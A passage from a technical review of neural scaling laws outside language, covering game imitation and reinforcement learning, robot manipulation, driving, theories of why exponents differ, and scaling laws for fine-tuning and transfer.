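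The continuous input reduces the computation per parameter so much that parameter count is a poor way to compare the sizes of the two designs. A tokenized behavior-cloning model processes 556 inputs for every action it predicts, while the continuous design processes one. With a million parameters, the tokenized model uses about a billion FLOP per prediction and the continuous one about 2 million. The tokenized model can therefore represent a much more complicated function with the same $N$, and it needs more training to reach its limit.

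Compression also matters for world models. When a tokenizer uses more tokens for an image, each token is easier to predict, so a smaller model and fewer examples should be enough. It isn't obvious whether the required model size or the required number of examples should shrink faster, and Pearce and colleagues offered no theory for it. But they found the same pattern in text as in the robot data. On a collection of books, the exponent was 0.66 with one token per character and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokenizer, which merges common sequences of characters. The tokenizer alone accounts for this gap of 0.22, which is larger than the gap between text and images in any of the multimodal studies described above.

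### Imitating programs that play games

Pearce and colleagues measured how well their behavior-cloning models predicted actions, but did not have them play. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) did both, using eight Atari games and NetHack, a difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Their models learned by imitating computer programs. For NetHack, the program was AutoAscend, which follows hand-written rules and supplied 55 billion steps of play.

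In every game, loss followed a power law, in many cases with a constant, and the average score improved smoothly as loss fell. For NetHack, IsoFLOP curves gave an exponent of 0.61 for model size (95 percent interval 0.52 to 0.71). When Tuyls and colleagues used score instead of loss, the exponent was 0.51 (0.43 to 0.59). For a training set of 40 billion steps, the loss law gave a model size of 138 million parameters, and the score law gave 32 million. A developer who wants a high score might therefore train a model about four times too large by using the loss law.

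That difference depends partly on the method. A surface fitted to all the scores gave an exponent of 0.605, with an interval of only 0.601 to 0.610. The two intervals for score do not overlap, so at least one is too narrow. Tuyls and colleagues also warn that the exact exponents are uncertain because they took their losses from partway through runs with a constant learning rate.

The models reached the demonstrator's score in most of the Atari games, but in NetHack the scaling law levels off well below it. The best model scored 7,784 points in one role, compared with an average of 17,274 in the dataset. One reason may be that AutoAscend uses information that the model lacks. It keeps track of events far in the past, and the models' loss kept falling as their context length increased to about 4,096. It also checks the player's inventory, which earlier models often could not see. The constant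 in a scaling law may reflect what the model cannot observe, as well as any randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

### Reward and intrinsic performance

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards instead of copying a demonstrator. Researchers usually have no cross-entropy loss to plot, and the score may not rise smoothly with compute because it depends on how the designers award points. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten more for reaching the end of a level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more, so an agent that improves steadily can still see its score rise unevenly.

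In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), then at OpenAI, addressed this problem by replacing the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum training compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the same family. Suppose, using invented numbers, that averaging 10 points takes at least $10^{15}$ FLOP and averaging 15 takes at least $2 \times 10^{15}$. An agent that averages 15 then has twice the intrinsic performance of one that averages 10. If a badly chosen model took $10^{16}$ FLOP to reach 10 points, its intrinsic performance is still $10^{15}$.

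For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ interactions with the game, intrinsic performance $I$ approximately followed a law with the same two terms as the one for text:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\gamma}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$I$ is defined to equal compute for the most efficient models, so the power law in compute follows from this definition. The finding is that one formula fits the learning curves of models of many sizes. The definition also fixes $\gamma$, through $1/\gamma = 1/\alpha + 1/\beta$, and $a$ is again $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

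The exponent $a$ was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for three simple video games, including StarPilot, and about 0.76 for a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values because they took their measurements partway through long runs and did not train some of their models for long enough. They could not rule out that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere.

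The amount of training needed varied much more than the exponents. Hilton and colleagues also turned handwritten-digit recognition into a game, with a reward for each correct label, and found an exponent close to the one for Dota 2. But a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training for Dota 2. They think the main reason is the delay between an action and its reward. They artificially lengthened this delay in the digit game by having the algorithm credit each reward to more of the preceding actions. The number of interactions needed for 99 percent accuracy grew roughly linearly with the delay, while the exponent changed little.

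Intrinsic performance cannot forecast scores, because it rates an agent by the compute that other agents needed to match it. Forecasting requires a measure that improves smoothly without being converted into compute. Hilton and colleagues found such a measure for two games. In CoinRun, another simple game, it was the ratio of failures to successes, and in Dota 2 it was a player rating similar to the Elo ratings used in chess.

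In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind extended Elo ratings to single-player games. They tested every agent on the same 1,024 levels, compared the agents in pairs, and calculated the ratings by counting the higher score on each level as a win. Between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP, the best rating rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 points in Craftax, a survival game, for every tenfold increase in compute. An agent with ten times the compute of its opponent would therefore win about 80 percent of the comparisons in StarPilot and about 78 percent in Craftax.

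At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the predicted ratings were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points of win rate, and predictions of the average score were much worse. At $10^{19}$, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games. In Craftax, agents of the recommended size gained only 123 points from the last tenfold increase, so the straight-line trend may be starting to bend. Even so, the largest Craftax agent set a record of 54.0 percent on the game's benchmark. The previous best was 20.6 percent, but that agent used 4 billion frames of play, compared with 135 billion for the new one.

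Zheng and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate as functions of compute and trained separate models for each budget. They measured model size by the compute used per frame, which avoids the problem with parameter counts. The best model size grew with compute as $C^{0.44}$ in StarPilot and $C^{0.43}$ in Craftax. This is some evidence that the high exponents from 2023 came partly from the method, although the 2023 work also used different algorithms.

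In Craftax, the overall trend was smooth, but a larger model beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, lost to it at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and beat it again at $10^{15}$. At about the middle budget, agents learned to enter the dungeon, where the rewards are greater, and stopped fighting the enemies outside. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model did better there because replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller model had trained on more of the game. They doubt that a single scaling law applies to all reinforcement learning. A rating is also only relative, so a developer can't use a forecast of it to tell whether the agent will be good enough for a particular use.

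### Why robot evidence is thinner

Thousands of copies of a game can run at once, but robots have to act in real time. People usually collect the data by operating a robot by hand, so each machine provides less than 24 hours of data a day. Testing is also slow. Running 100 one-minute trials of each of 80 models would take one robot 133 hours, plus the time to put the objects back. Laboratories also use different robots, objects and definitions of success.

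Robot data can contain less information than its volume suggests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot recordings are highly correlated, so much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. Consistent with this, *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a scaling law developed for repeated text closely predicted how a robot model's validation loss changed as the amount of data grew, with model size fixed.

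Because individual studies are small, Sartor and Thompson (2024) pooled them in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. They searched 327 papers for results at several scales and fitted a separate curve to each set, using a power law plus a constant for the failure rate:

| What grows | Number of fits | Mean exponent | Reducible failure rate left after a 10-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 53% |
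| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 57% |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 72% |

The mean exponent for data was 0.389 on tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.155 on new tasks. Ten times as much data would therefore remove 59 percent of the reducible failures on tasks it had seen, but only 30 percent on new ones.

These averages are weak evidence for a law. Sartor and Thompson accepted sets with only three data points, and their formula has three constants, so it can often pass through all three points exactly. They report that power laws fitted much better than straight lines, but a straight line has only two constants. The median study varied the amount of data by only a factor of ten. Sartor and Thompson also focused on exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13 percent of the fits, including any in which more data made the robot worse.

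There is also less independent evidence than the number of fits suggests. The 131 data fits come from at most 20 papers, and all 24 compute fits come from one. That paper varied how long its models trained, and Sartor and Thompson estimated the compute from the hardware and training time. They conclude that robot performance scales faster than language, but they compare failure rates with cross-entropy losses, which are different quantities. The meta-analysis does support the more modest conclusion that robots usually improve with more data and improve less on unfamiliar tasks.

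### Experiments on robot manipulation

Controlled experiments show more clearly which data help. Lin and colleagues taught robots single tasks from demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld gripper, then tested them with new objects in new places. According to *Physical AI*, success roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects, while more demonstrations soon stopped helping. Sartor and Thompson give exponents of 0.446 to 0.844. *Teach and Grow* (2026) also concludes from large imitation experiments that variety often helps more than repetition. A scaling law for robots may therefore need to include the number of places and objects, since a thousand hours of data from one kitchen are not equivalent to a thousand hours from many kitchens.

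Precision raises the need for data even faster. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. In each, the failure rate fell as a power law in the amount of data. But when the required precision $P$ changed, the data needed for a given success rate followed

$$\log N_{\text{data}} = \frac{k}{P-c} + \text{constant},$$

where $k$ and $c$ are fitted constants. As $P$ approaches $c$, the amount of data needed grows without limit and much faster than a power law. Scripted programs or trained agents provided the demonstrations, so the results may differ for human demonstrators, who are less consistent.

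In 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported on its blog that it had trained models on over 270,000 hours of real manipulation, the largest robot dataset in these comparisons. Prediction error followed a power law in the amount of data, and small models stopped improving. This resembles the results for text, but the company's scaling curves show how well the models predicted actions, while Lin and colleagues measured how often robots completed a task in an unfamiliar place.

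### Driving

The largest published scaling study of physical behavior covers driving, because cars collect data during ordinary use. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their models used five seconds of movements, the road layout and the traffic lights to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets.

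The best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.63 \pm 0.08}$, and the best number of training examples grew as $C^{0.44 \pm 0.06}$. These ranges exclude an even split of compute between model size and data, but they do not account for errors in the experimental setup. All the models used the same batch size and peak learning rate, which may have raised the exponent for model size, as it did in experiments on text.

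The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same compute. A setup error is less likely to explain a difference that large. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a driving model needs a lot of data to cover rare situations, because most driving is uneventful, and that driving requires less stored knowledge than language. Small models also suit cars, whose computers have to react quickly.

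To see whether larger models drove better, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models to follow a route and tested them in simulated traffic. A run failed if the car crashed or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell as pre-training compute grew, consistent with a power law plus a constant, but they caution that they tested too small a range of compute to establish such a law.

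*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA-led study, trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving to predict the car's path over the next three seconds directly from camera images. The error in the predicted end point followed a power law plus a constant, but the curve fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 hours underestimated how much data was needed. It predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

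With all the data included, the curve implied that cutting the error by another 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5 percent cut would take about 273,000. These figures apply to one small model. A version with a larger image network matched its best result with about 3,000 hours, so the apparent data limit was partly due to the model.

When Naumann and colleagues let the models drive in a simulator, more data stopped helping early. On two highway routes, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving at around 1 km, once the training data reached 256 hours. Enlarging the part of the network that plans the path did not help. A likely reason is that human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering.

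The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why only Waymo's models kept improving. Waymo increased model size along with data and gave its models a structured description of the scene, while NVIDIA's models had to work from simulated images that looked different from real ones. NVIDIA's test also covered little beyond staying in lane.

The plateau may also occur because a planned path provides very little training signal for each image, as in behavior cloning for games. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains a driving model to predict future images as well as actions, and reports that the extra signal increases the benefit of more data.

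## Why the exponents agree or differ

Exponents for images, proteins, games and driving vary widely. Some of the variation comes from the data and some from how researchers fit their curves. Leaving out the irreducible loss has the largest effect.

### What a missing constant does to an exponent

Suppose that loss is $L = E + R$, where $E$ is the irreducible constant and the reducible part $R$ falls with compute as $C^{-\alpha}$. A researcher who leaves out $E$ and fits a straight line to $\log L$ against $\log C$ measures the slope of the whole loss:

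$$-\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln C} = \alpha \times \frac{R}{L}$$

The apparent exponent equals the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If 30 percent of the loss is reducible, a true exponent of 0.17 appears as $0.17 \times 0.30 \approx 0.05$.

Published exponents for text differ by about this much. The 0.048 that Henighan and colleagues listed in 2020 comes from a fit without a constant. In 2026 Wu and colleagues fitted a constant of about 1.83 nats and got 0.198. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports that an exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, closely matches the Chinchilla data with a constant of 1.76. Its formula, $L = 1.76 + 1710/C^{1/6}$, gives these values:

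| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible share | Apparent exponent without a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 2.93 | 40% | 0.066 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.55 | 31% | 0.052 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.30 | 24% | 0.039 |
| $10^{23}$ (extrapolated) | 2.01 | 12% | 0.021 |

A fit without a constant between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP would give the old value of 0.048. But the missing constant may not explain the whole difference, because the 2020 data extended to GPT-3, at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a bend as strong as the one in the table should have been visible at that scale.

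Including a constant creates a smaller problem, because the exponent then depends on the constant's value. The losses in the table at $10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP give an exponent of 0.14 if the constant is 1.6, 0.167 if it is 1.76, and 0.20 if it is 1.9. The gap between 0.167 and 0.198 is therefore too small to interpret.

These corrections change the comparison between domains. In the 2020 results, text seemed to improve far more slowly with compute than images did, with an exponent of 0.048 against 0.10 to 0.19. When the text fit includes a constant, its curve is about as steep as the steepest image curve. The protein exponent of 0.027 for next-token models was also fitted without a constant, and it would correspond to an exponent of 1/6 with one if 16 percent of the loss were reducible. The effect can be extreme, as with particle jets, whose exponent for model size is 0.43 with a constant.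 Less than 1 percent of even the smallest jet model's loss is reducible, so a fit without a constant would give about 0.003.

### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Photographs of a head turning from side to side and up and down may contain thousands of pixels, but they vary in only two ways. The relevant dimension also depends on the task, since a model can ignore variation that does not affect its predictions.

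Imagine the data as a cube with $d$ dimensions, which the model divides into small cells of side $s$. It needs about $s^{-d}$ cells, so the number of parameters grows as $N \propto s^{-d}$. Many networks approximate a smooth function by a flat piece in each cell, with an error proportional to $s^2$. Squared-error loss is then proportional to $s^4$, and so is the reducible part of cross-entropy. Substituting $s = N^{-1/d}$ gives

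$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}.$$

Halving the side of the cells cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 but takes $2^d$ times the parameters. Data that vary in more ways should therefore have smaller exponents. The formula implies these dimensions:

| Data | Exponent for model size | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 17 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 31 |
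| Text, fitted without a constant | 0.07 | 57 |
| Text, Chinchilla fit with a constant | 0.34 | 12 |

This only rewrites the exponents, so testing it requires measuring $d$ separately. Sharma and Kaplan did this using the final layer of trained networks, where each input produces a list of numbers that they treated as a point in space. They compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for a share $2^{-d}$ of the points, or a quarter of them in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

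The theory fit artificial data well. "Student" networks learned to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and $4/\alpha$ closely matched the measured dimension. When the teacher was the sum of a three-input function and a separate six-input function, the exponent depended only on the larger one, as the theory predicts for a student that learns the two separately. The formula also worked for a simple classifier of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but the power laws for three other image collections were less clear.

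The results were weaker for text. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model, while the text exponent of 0.076 implied 53. They considered this consistent with the theory, because $4/d$ is only a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher when the data has a simple structure. However, their 0.076 describes the whole loss, and the theory concerns only the reducible part. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, which does describe the reducible part, implies a dimension of 12. The limit therefore holds, but a forecaster who used $4/90$ would have predicted an exponent of 0.044, far below the measured 0.34.

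A proper test in a new domain would measure $d$ in a small model and state the predicted exponent before training larger models and fitting their losses, including a constant term in the fit. A small model should be enough, since the measured dimension changed by only about 10 percent across model sizes. An exponent clearly below $4/d$ would count against the theory, while one far above it would be consistent with the theory but make it useless for forecasting. Images would be a good test case because the dimension should nearly double between 8×8 and 32×32 pixels, although the neighbor method becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions.

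### Patterns and skills that become rarer

Other theories assume that data contain a few important patterns and a long tail of minor ones. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) describes the tail with the data's spectrum, which lists how much of the variation each independent pattern explains. If the $i$-th pattern explains an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+s)}$, a model that has learned the first $n$ patterns misses an amount about proportional to $n^{-s}$. In simple linear models, the number of patterns learned grows in proportion to either parameters or data, so both exponents equal $s$. For smooth data, the spectrum depends on the dimension, which connects this theory to the previous one.

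Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the 100 categories of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding random noise to the images strongly affected it. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. They identified conditions in which the exponent is 1 for any dataset, such as training a very small model on far more data than it has parameters. A steep exponent in a small study may therefore come from the size of the experiment rather than the domain.

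The blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) extends the argument to all sufficiently flexible networks and natural datasets, but it is labeled "pretty uncertain" and does not explain why natural data have power-law spectra.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces patterns with separate skills or facts, each of which a model either has or lacks. If the $k$-th most common skill is useful with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, learning the $n$ most common skills leaves a reducible loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is $\alpha$. The loss falls more slowly with data because rare skills appear in few examples. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the number of skills it learns grows with dataset size $D$ only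 as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, so the exponent for data is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

They built an artificial task in which this happens, with 500 subtasks, each less frequent than the last. Networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. For this explanation to hold, predicting a token must usually draw on several skills.

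Michaud and colleagues also sorted a language model's predictions into likely skills and found, tentatively, that the skills' frequencies roughly fit the model-size exponent of 0.083 measured on six models. That exponent is close to Kaplan's for the whole loss, but the theory describes only the reducible loss, so the match would need checking with a constant for the irreducible loss. The predicted relation between the model-size and data exponents is easier to check. A model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, compared with 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.37 in the replication. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts exponents for model size well but usually underestimates those for training steps.

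### The case for fixed exponents

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT reject the idea that exponents come from power laws in the data. They attribute them to three general features of transformers:

- **Training time.** A function called softmax turns a network's output scores into probabilities. As the model becomes nearly certain of the right answers, the updates that drive learning shrink, and loss falls as training time to the power $-1/3$. In a single pass through the data, time is roughly proportional to $D$.
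- **Width.** A model represents more features than its width $m$ has room for. The features overlap and interfere, which causes an error proportional to $1/m$.
- **Depth.** The $\ell$ layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, leaving an error proportional to $1/\ell$.

The number of parameters is about $12m^2\ell$. If width and depth grow together, each grows as $N^{1/3}$, and the law becomes

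$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}}.$$

The best model size then grows as $C^{1/2}$, and the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$. Only the coefficients $c_N$ and $c_D$ and the constant $L_0$ depend on the data and the network's details.

The best support comes from fits that leave the exponents free. For the Chinchilla models, the exponents were 0.87 for width, 0.97 for depth and 0.34 for data. For Farseer, a separately designed family of language models, they were 0.30 for parameters and 0.35 for data. The Farseer exponent for parameters is about three standard errors below 1/3, so the exponents are only roughly fixed even for text. The coefficients vary more. Estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter range from 21 for Farseer to about 60 for the Pythia models, though the Pythia estimate is very uncertain.

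The theory would explain why better optimizers and network designs often lower a loss curve without making it steeper. It could also explain why transformers follow scaling laws on random walks, where the data need not contain a power law. None of the three mechanisms is specific to language, so they should apply to other data too if the model uses softmax and the right answers are fairly predictable. But all the paper's fits are to language models.

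### Testing the theories outside text

The compute-optimal split offers one test. Putting each theory's exponents into the standard law gives a prediction for $a$, the power at which the best model size grows with compute:

| Theory | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Predicted $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, in typical cases | $4/d$ | $4/d$ | 0.50 |
| Spectrum, in linear models | $s$ | $s$ | 0.50 |
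| Separate skills | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | $1/(2+\alpha)$, always below 0.50 |
| Fixed exponents | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |

None of these theories in its simple form gives a value above 0.50, but many of the values measured outside text are higher, including 0.58 and 0.78 for the two kinds of protein model, 0.69 for molecules and 0.63 for driving. Faulty training setups and the choice of fitting method could explain some of the difference, as they did for text.

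Comparisons within a single study are harder to dismiss. Changing only what the model predicts moved the exponent by 0.20 for proteins and by 0.46 for the game *Bleeding Edge*. Neither a universal even split nor a theory in which only the dataset matters can account for these gaps.

Liu and Gore could reply that these tasks do not meet their theory's conditions. They suggest that exponents depend on the data while a model's predictions are still spread over many possible tokens, as in early training on text. Protein models may never leave that stage, because their losses of 2.0 to 2.5 nats are not far below the 3.0 nats of random guessing. The same may be true of jet models, whose predictions of the next particle remain very uncertain. This reply would preserve the theory for text, but forecasters would have to check how predictable a new domain's tokens are before assuming an exponent of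 1/3 there.

The split is a poor guide to the loss exponents because it depends only on their ratio. Henighan and colleagues found similar splits in every domain but quite different loss exponents for compute. Some, such as 0.17 for mathematics and 0.16 for 16×16 images, are close to the 1/6 that *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts, but the 0.10 for 32×32 images is not.

The multimodal experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues are a better test of the loss exponents. Their text exponent of 0.34 almost exactly matches Liu and Gore's prediction, but their image exponent of about 0.5 does not, even though the split was nearly even for both. This is the clearest evidence here against fixed loss exponents, although it comes from one study whose image loss also included captions.

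### Has any theory predicted an exponent in advance?

None of these theories has predicted an exponent for natural data before anyone had measured it. The value of 1/3 came after the Chinchilla results, and the successful predictions from dimension were mostly for artificial data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, where they calculated the data exponent from two statistics of a text, without fitting anything to the loss curve they wanted to predict.

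The first statistic measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$ is not the loss exponent for data.) A dataset of $D$ tokens has random noise of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so a model can detect only correlations stronger than that. The longest useful distance therefore grows as $D^{1/(2\beta)}$. The second statistic measures how much earlier tokens help, with the reducible uncertainty about the next token falling as $n^{-\gamma}$ when the model can use $n$ of them. Combining the two gives

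$$L - E \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, $\beta$ was 0.88 and $\gamma$ was 0.325. Doubling the useful distance requires $2^{1.76} \approx 3.4$ times as much data and cuts the reducible loss by 20 percent. The predicted exponent was 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed with the measured loss curves within the uncertainties.

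This was still not a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the loss curves appeared in the same paper and Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of models they had already trained. Different network designs gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The experiments were small, with useful distances of only a few tens of tokens.

Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents are well below the 1/3 that Liu and Gore expect. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. The irreducible constant may also contribute to the gap, because Cagnetta and colleagues compared their curves by rescaling the whole loss without subtracting a constant. Their calculation could also be tried on proteins or sound, where the two statistics it uses can be estimated from a modest dataset before anyone trains the larger models.

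## Fine-tuning and the transfer of learning between domains

When data are scarce, developers often take a model pre-trained on more plentiful data and fine-tune it on the smaller dataset, rather than train a model from scratch (from random parameters). A fine-tuning scaling law relates performance after fine-tuning to the size of the pre-trained model, the amount of pre-training data and the amount of fine-tuning data. Forecasters mainly need to know how far abundant data, such as text, can replace scarce data, such as robot recordings.

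Measuring how transfer scales takes many training runs, because researchers have to fine-tune each pre-trained model on datasets of several sizes and also train matching models from scratch. There is therefore much less evidence than for pre-training, and a typical fine-tuning study covers only one pair of datasets or one pre-trained model.

### How much data pre-training replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pre-training in units of data. They trained some transformers to predict Python code from scratch, and fine-tuned others on Python after pre-training them on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. Subtracting the Python that the fine-tuned model had actually seen gives the "effective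 data transferred", $D_T$. When fine-tuning data were scarce, it followed

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^{4} \times D_F^{0.18} \times N^{0.38},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and $N$ is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings.

Take a model with 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python:

$$D_T \approx 1.9 \times 10^{4} \times 12.0 \times 1{,}096 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{8}.$$

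If a developer collects 1 million characters of Python, pre-training replaces about 250 million more ($D_T$), or 250 times the collected amount. If the developer collects 10 million, $D_T$ rises only to about 380 million, or 38 times the collected amount. A model ten times as large would multiply $D_T$ by 2.4.

Model size matters in domains with little data. With a small, fixed amount of Python code, the models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size because they had run out of data. The pre-trained models kept improving as they grew, though more slowly than with plentiful Python.

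Hernandez and colleagues also pre-trained models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The exponent for model size was again 0.38, but the exponent for fine-tuning data fell to 0.096 and the constant rose to $2.1 \times 10^{5}$. In the example above, $D_T$ would be about 870 million characters, 3.5 times as much as with text alone. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model-size exponent depends on the network and the target data, and that the fine-tuning-data exponent measures how close the pre-training data are to the target. Two pre-training datasets and one target are too few to confirm this.

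Ordinary web text contains some code, which could have explained part of the benefit. Without any fine-tuning, the larger text models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pre-training data. If code already in the text had explained the whole benefit, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. It rose 4.5 times, so most of the original benefit must have come from the text itself.

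The law gives an amount of data, and converting that to a loss requires a good scaling law for Python models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues could not fit one. They think more careful tuning would have helped, since they used settings meant for training on text.

### When pre-training does harm

The formula for $D_T$ always gives a positive number, so it cannot describe cases where pre-training makes a model worse. Hernandez and colleagues found such cases among their smallest models. Models of about 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python than when pre-trained on text first.

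Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python data a model of each size needs to come within 1 percent of its best possible loss. Small pre-trained models still lagged behind models trained from scratch when they had 10 or even 100 times that amount. The researchers call this "ossification", meaning that pre-training leaves the parameters in a state from which they adapt poorly. The law for $D_T$ was reliable only up to about a tenth of the estimated amount.

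They did not test whether better settings would fix ossification, and they note that large models might behave differently. The risk seems greatest for a small model in a domain with plenty of data, where a developer has little reason to pre-train on data from another domain.

### Adding the amount of pre-training

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pre-training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, did so with language models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to translate and summarize. They proposed the law

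$$L = E + \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D_F^{\beta}},$$

where $X$ is either the model size or the amount of pre-training data.

In this law the effects of $X$ and $D_F$ multiply, whereas the usual pre-training law adds a term for model size to a term for data. If the effects multiply, doubling the fine-tuning data removes the same percentage of the reducible loss from every model, rather than the same number of nats, as it would if they added. For translation from English to German, the multiplying form predicted unseen results better when model size varied, with an average error of 0.0048 against 0.0079. When pre-training data varied, the two forms predicted equally well. The multiplying form cannot hold without limit, because it implies that even a tiny model would reach the irreducible loss with enough fine-tuning data.

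In most cases a larger model helped more than additional pre-training data, although the difference depended heavily on the task. The test of pre-training data was weaker than the test of model size, because it used only models with 1 billion parameters and varied the data only about threefold. The scaling law's predictions were also far off for some of the models with 16 billion parameters, partly because one of them had trained unstably.

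The method of fine-tuning matters too. Developers can update all the parameters, or freeze them and train a small set of new ones, which takes less memory. Zhang and colleagues found that extra fine-tuning data helped much more when all the parameters could change, and that making the set of new parameters larger hardly helped.

A later test on mathematics problems shows how hard it is to estimate these exponents precisely. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods that freeze the original model, using 100,000 to 500,000 problems. For models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.26 and 0.27 with one method and 0.22 and 0.26 with the other. The 95 percent interval for the last exponent ran from 0.10 to 0.48, so a fivefold range of data was too narrow to distinguish the methods.

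### The transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much would remain to be learned after unlimited pre-training. The study used a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for images in 2021:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + G\right)\frac{1}{D_F^{\beta}}$$

$P$ is the number of pre-training steps. As $P$ grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, leaving only $G$, the "transfer gap". If $G$ is small, more pre-training is a cheap way to improve the model. If $G$ is large, the developer needs more fine-tuning data.

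Barnett took one language model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved at 15 points during its pre-training, and fine-tuned it on samples from five datasets. The last column below uses the fitted constants to calculate how far the loss would still be above $E$ after unlimited pre-training and 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap $G$ | Irreducible loss $E$ | Reducible loss left (nats) |
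|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 0.11 |
| Genome of a domestic cat | 0.55 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| Encyclopedia of a fictional world | 2.57 | 0.54 | 1.10 |

The encyclopedia has the largest gap, which makes sense because text about the real world can't teach a model invented biographies. By the end of the model's pre-training, the term $A/P^{\alpha}$ for this dataset had fallen to about 0.05, compared with 2.57 for $G$, so further pre-training of the same model would have been almost useless.

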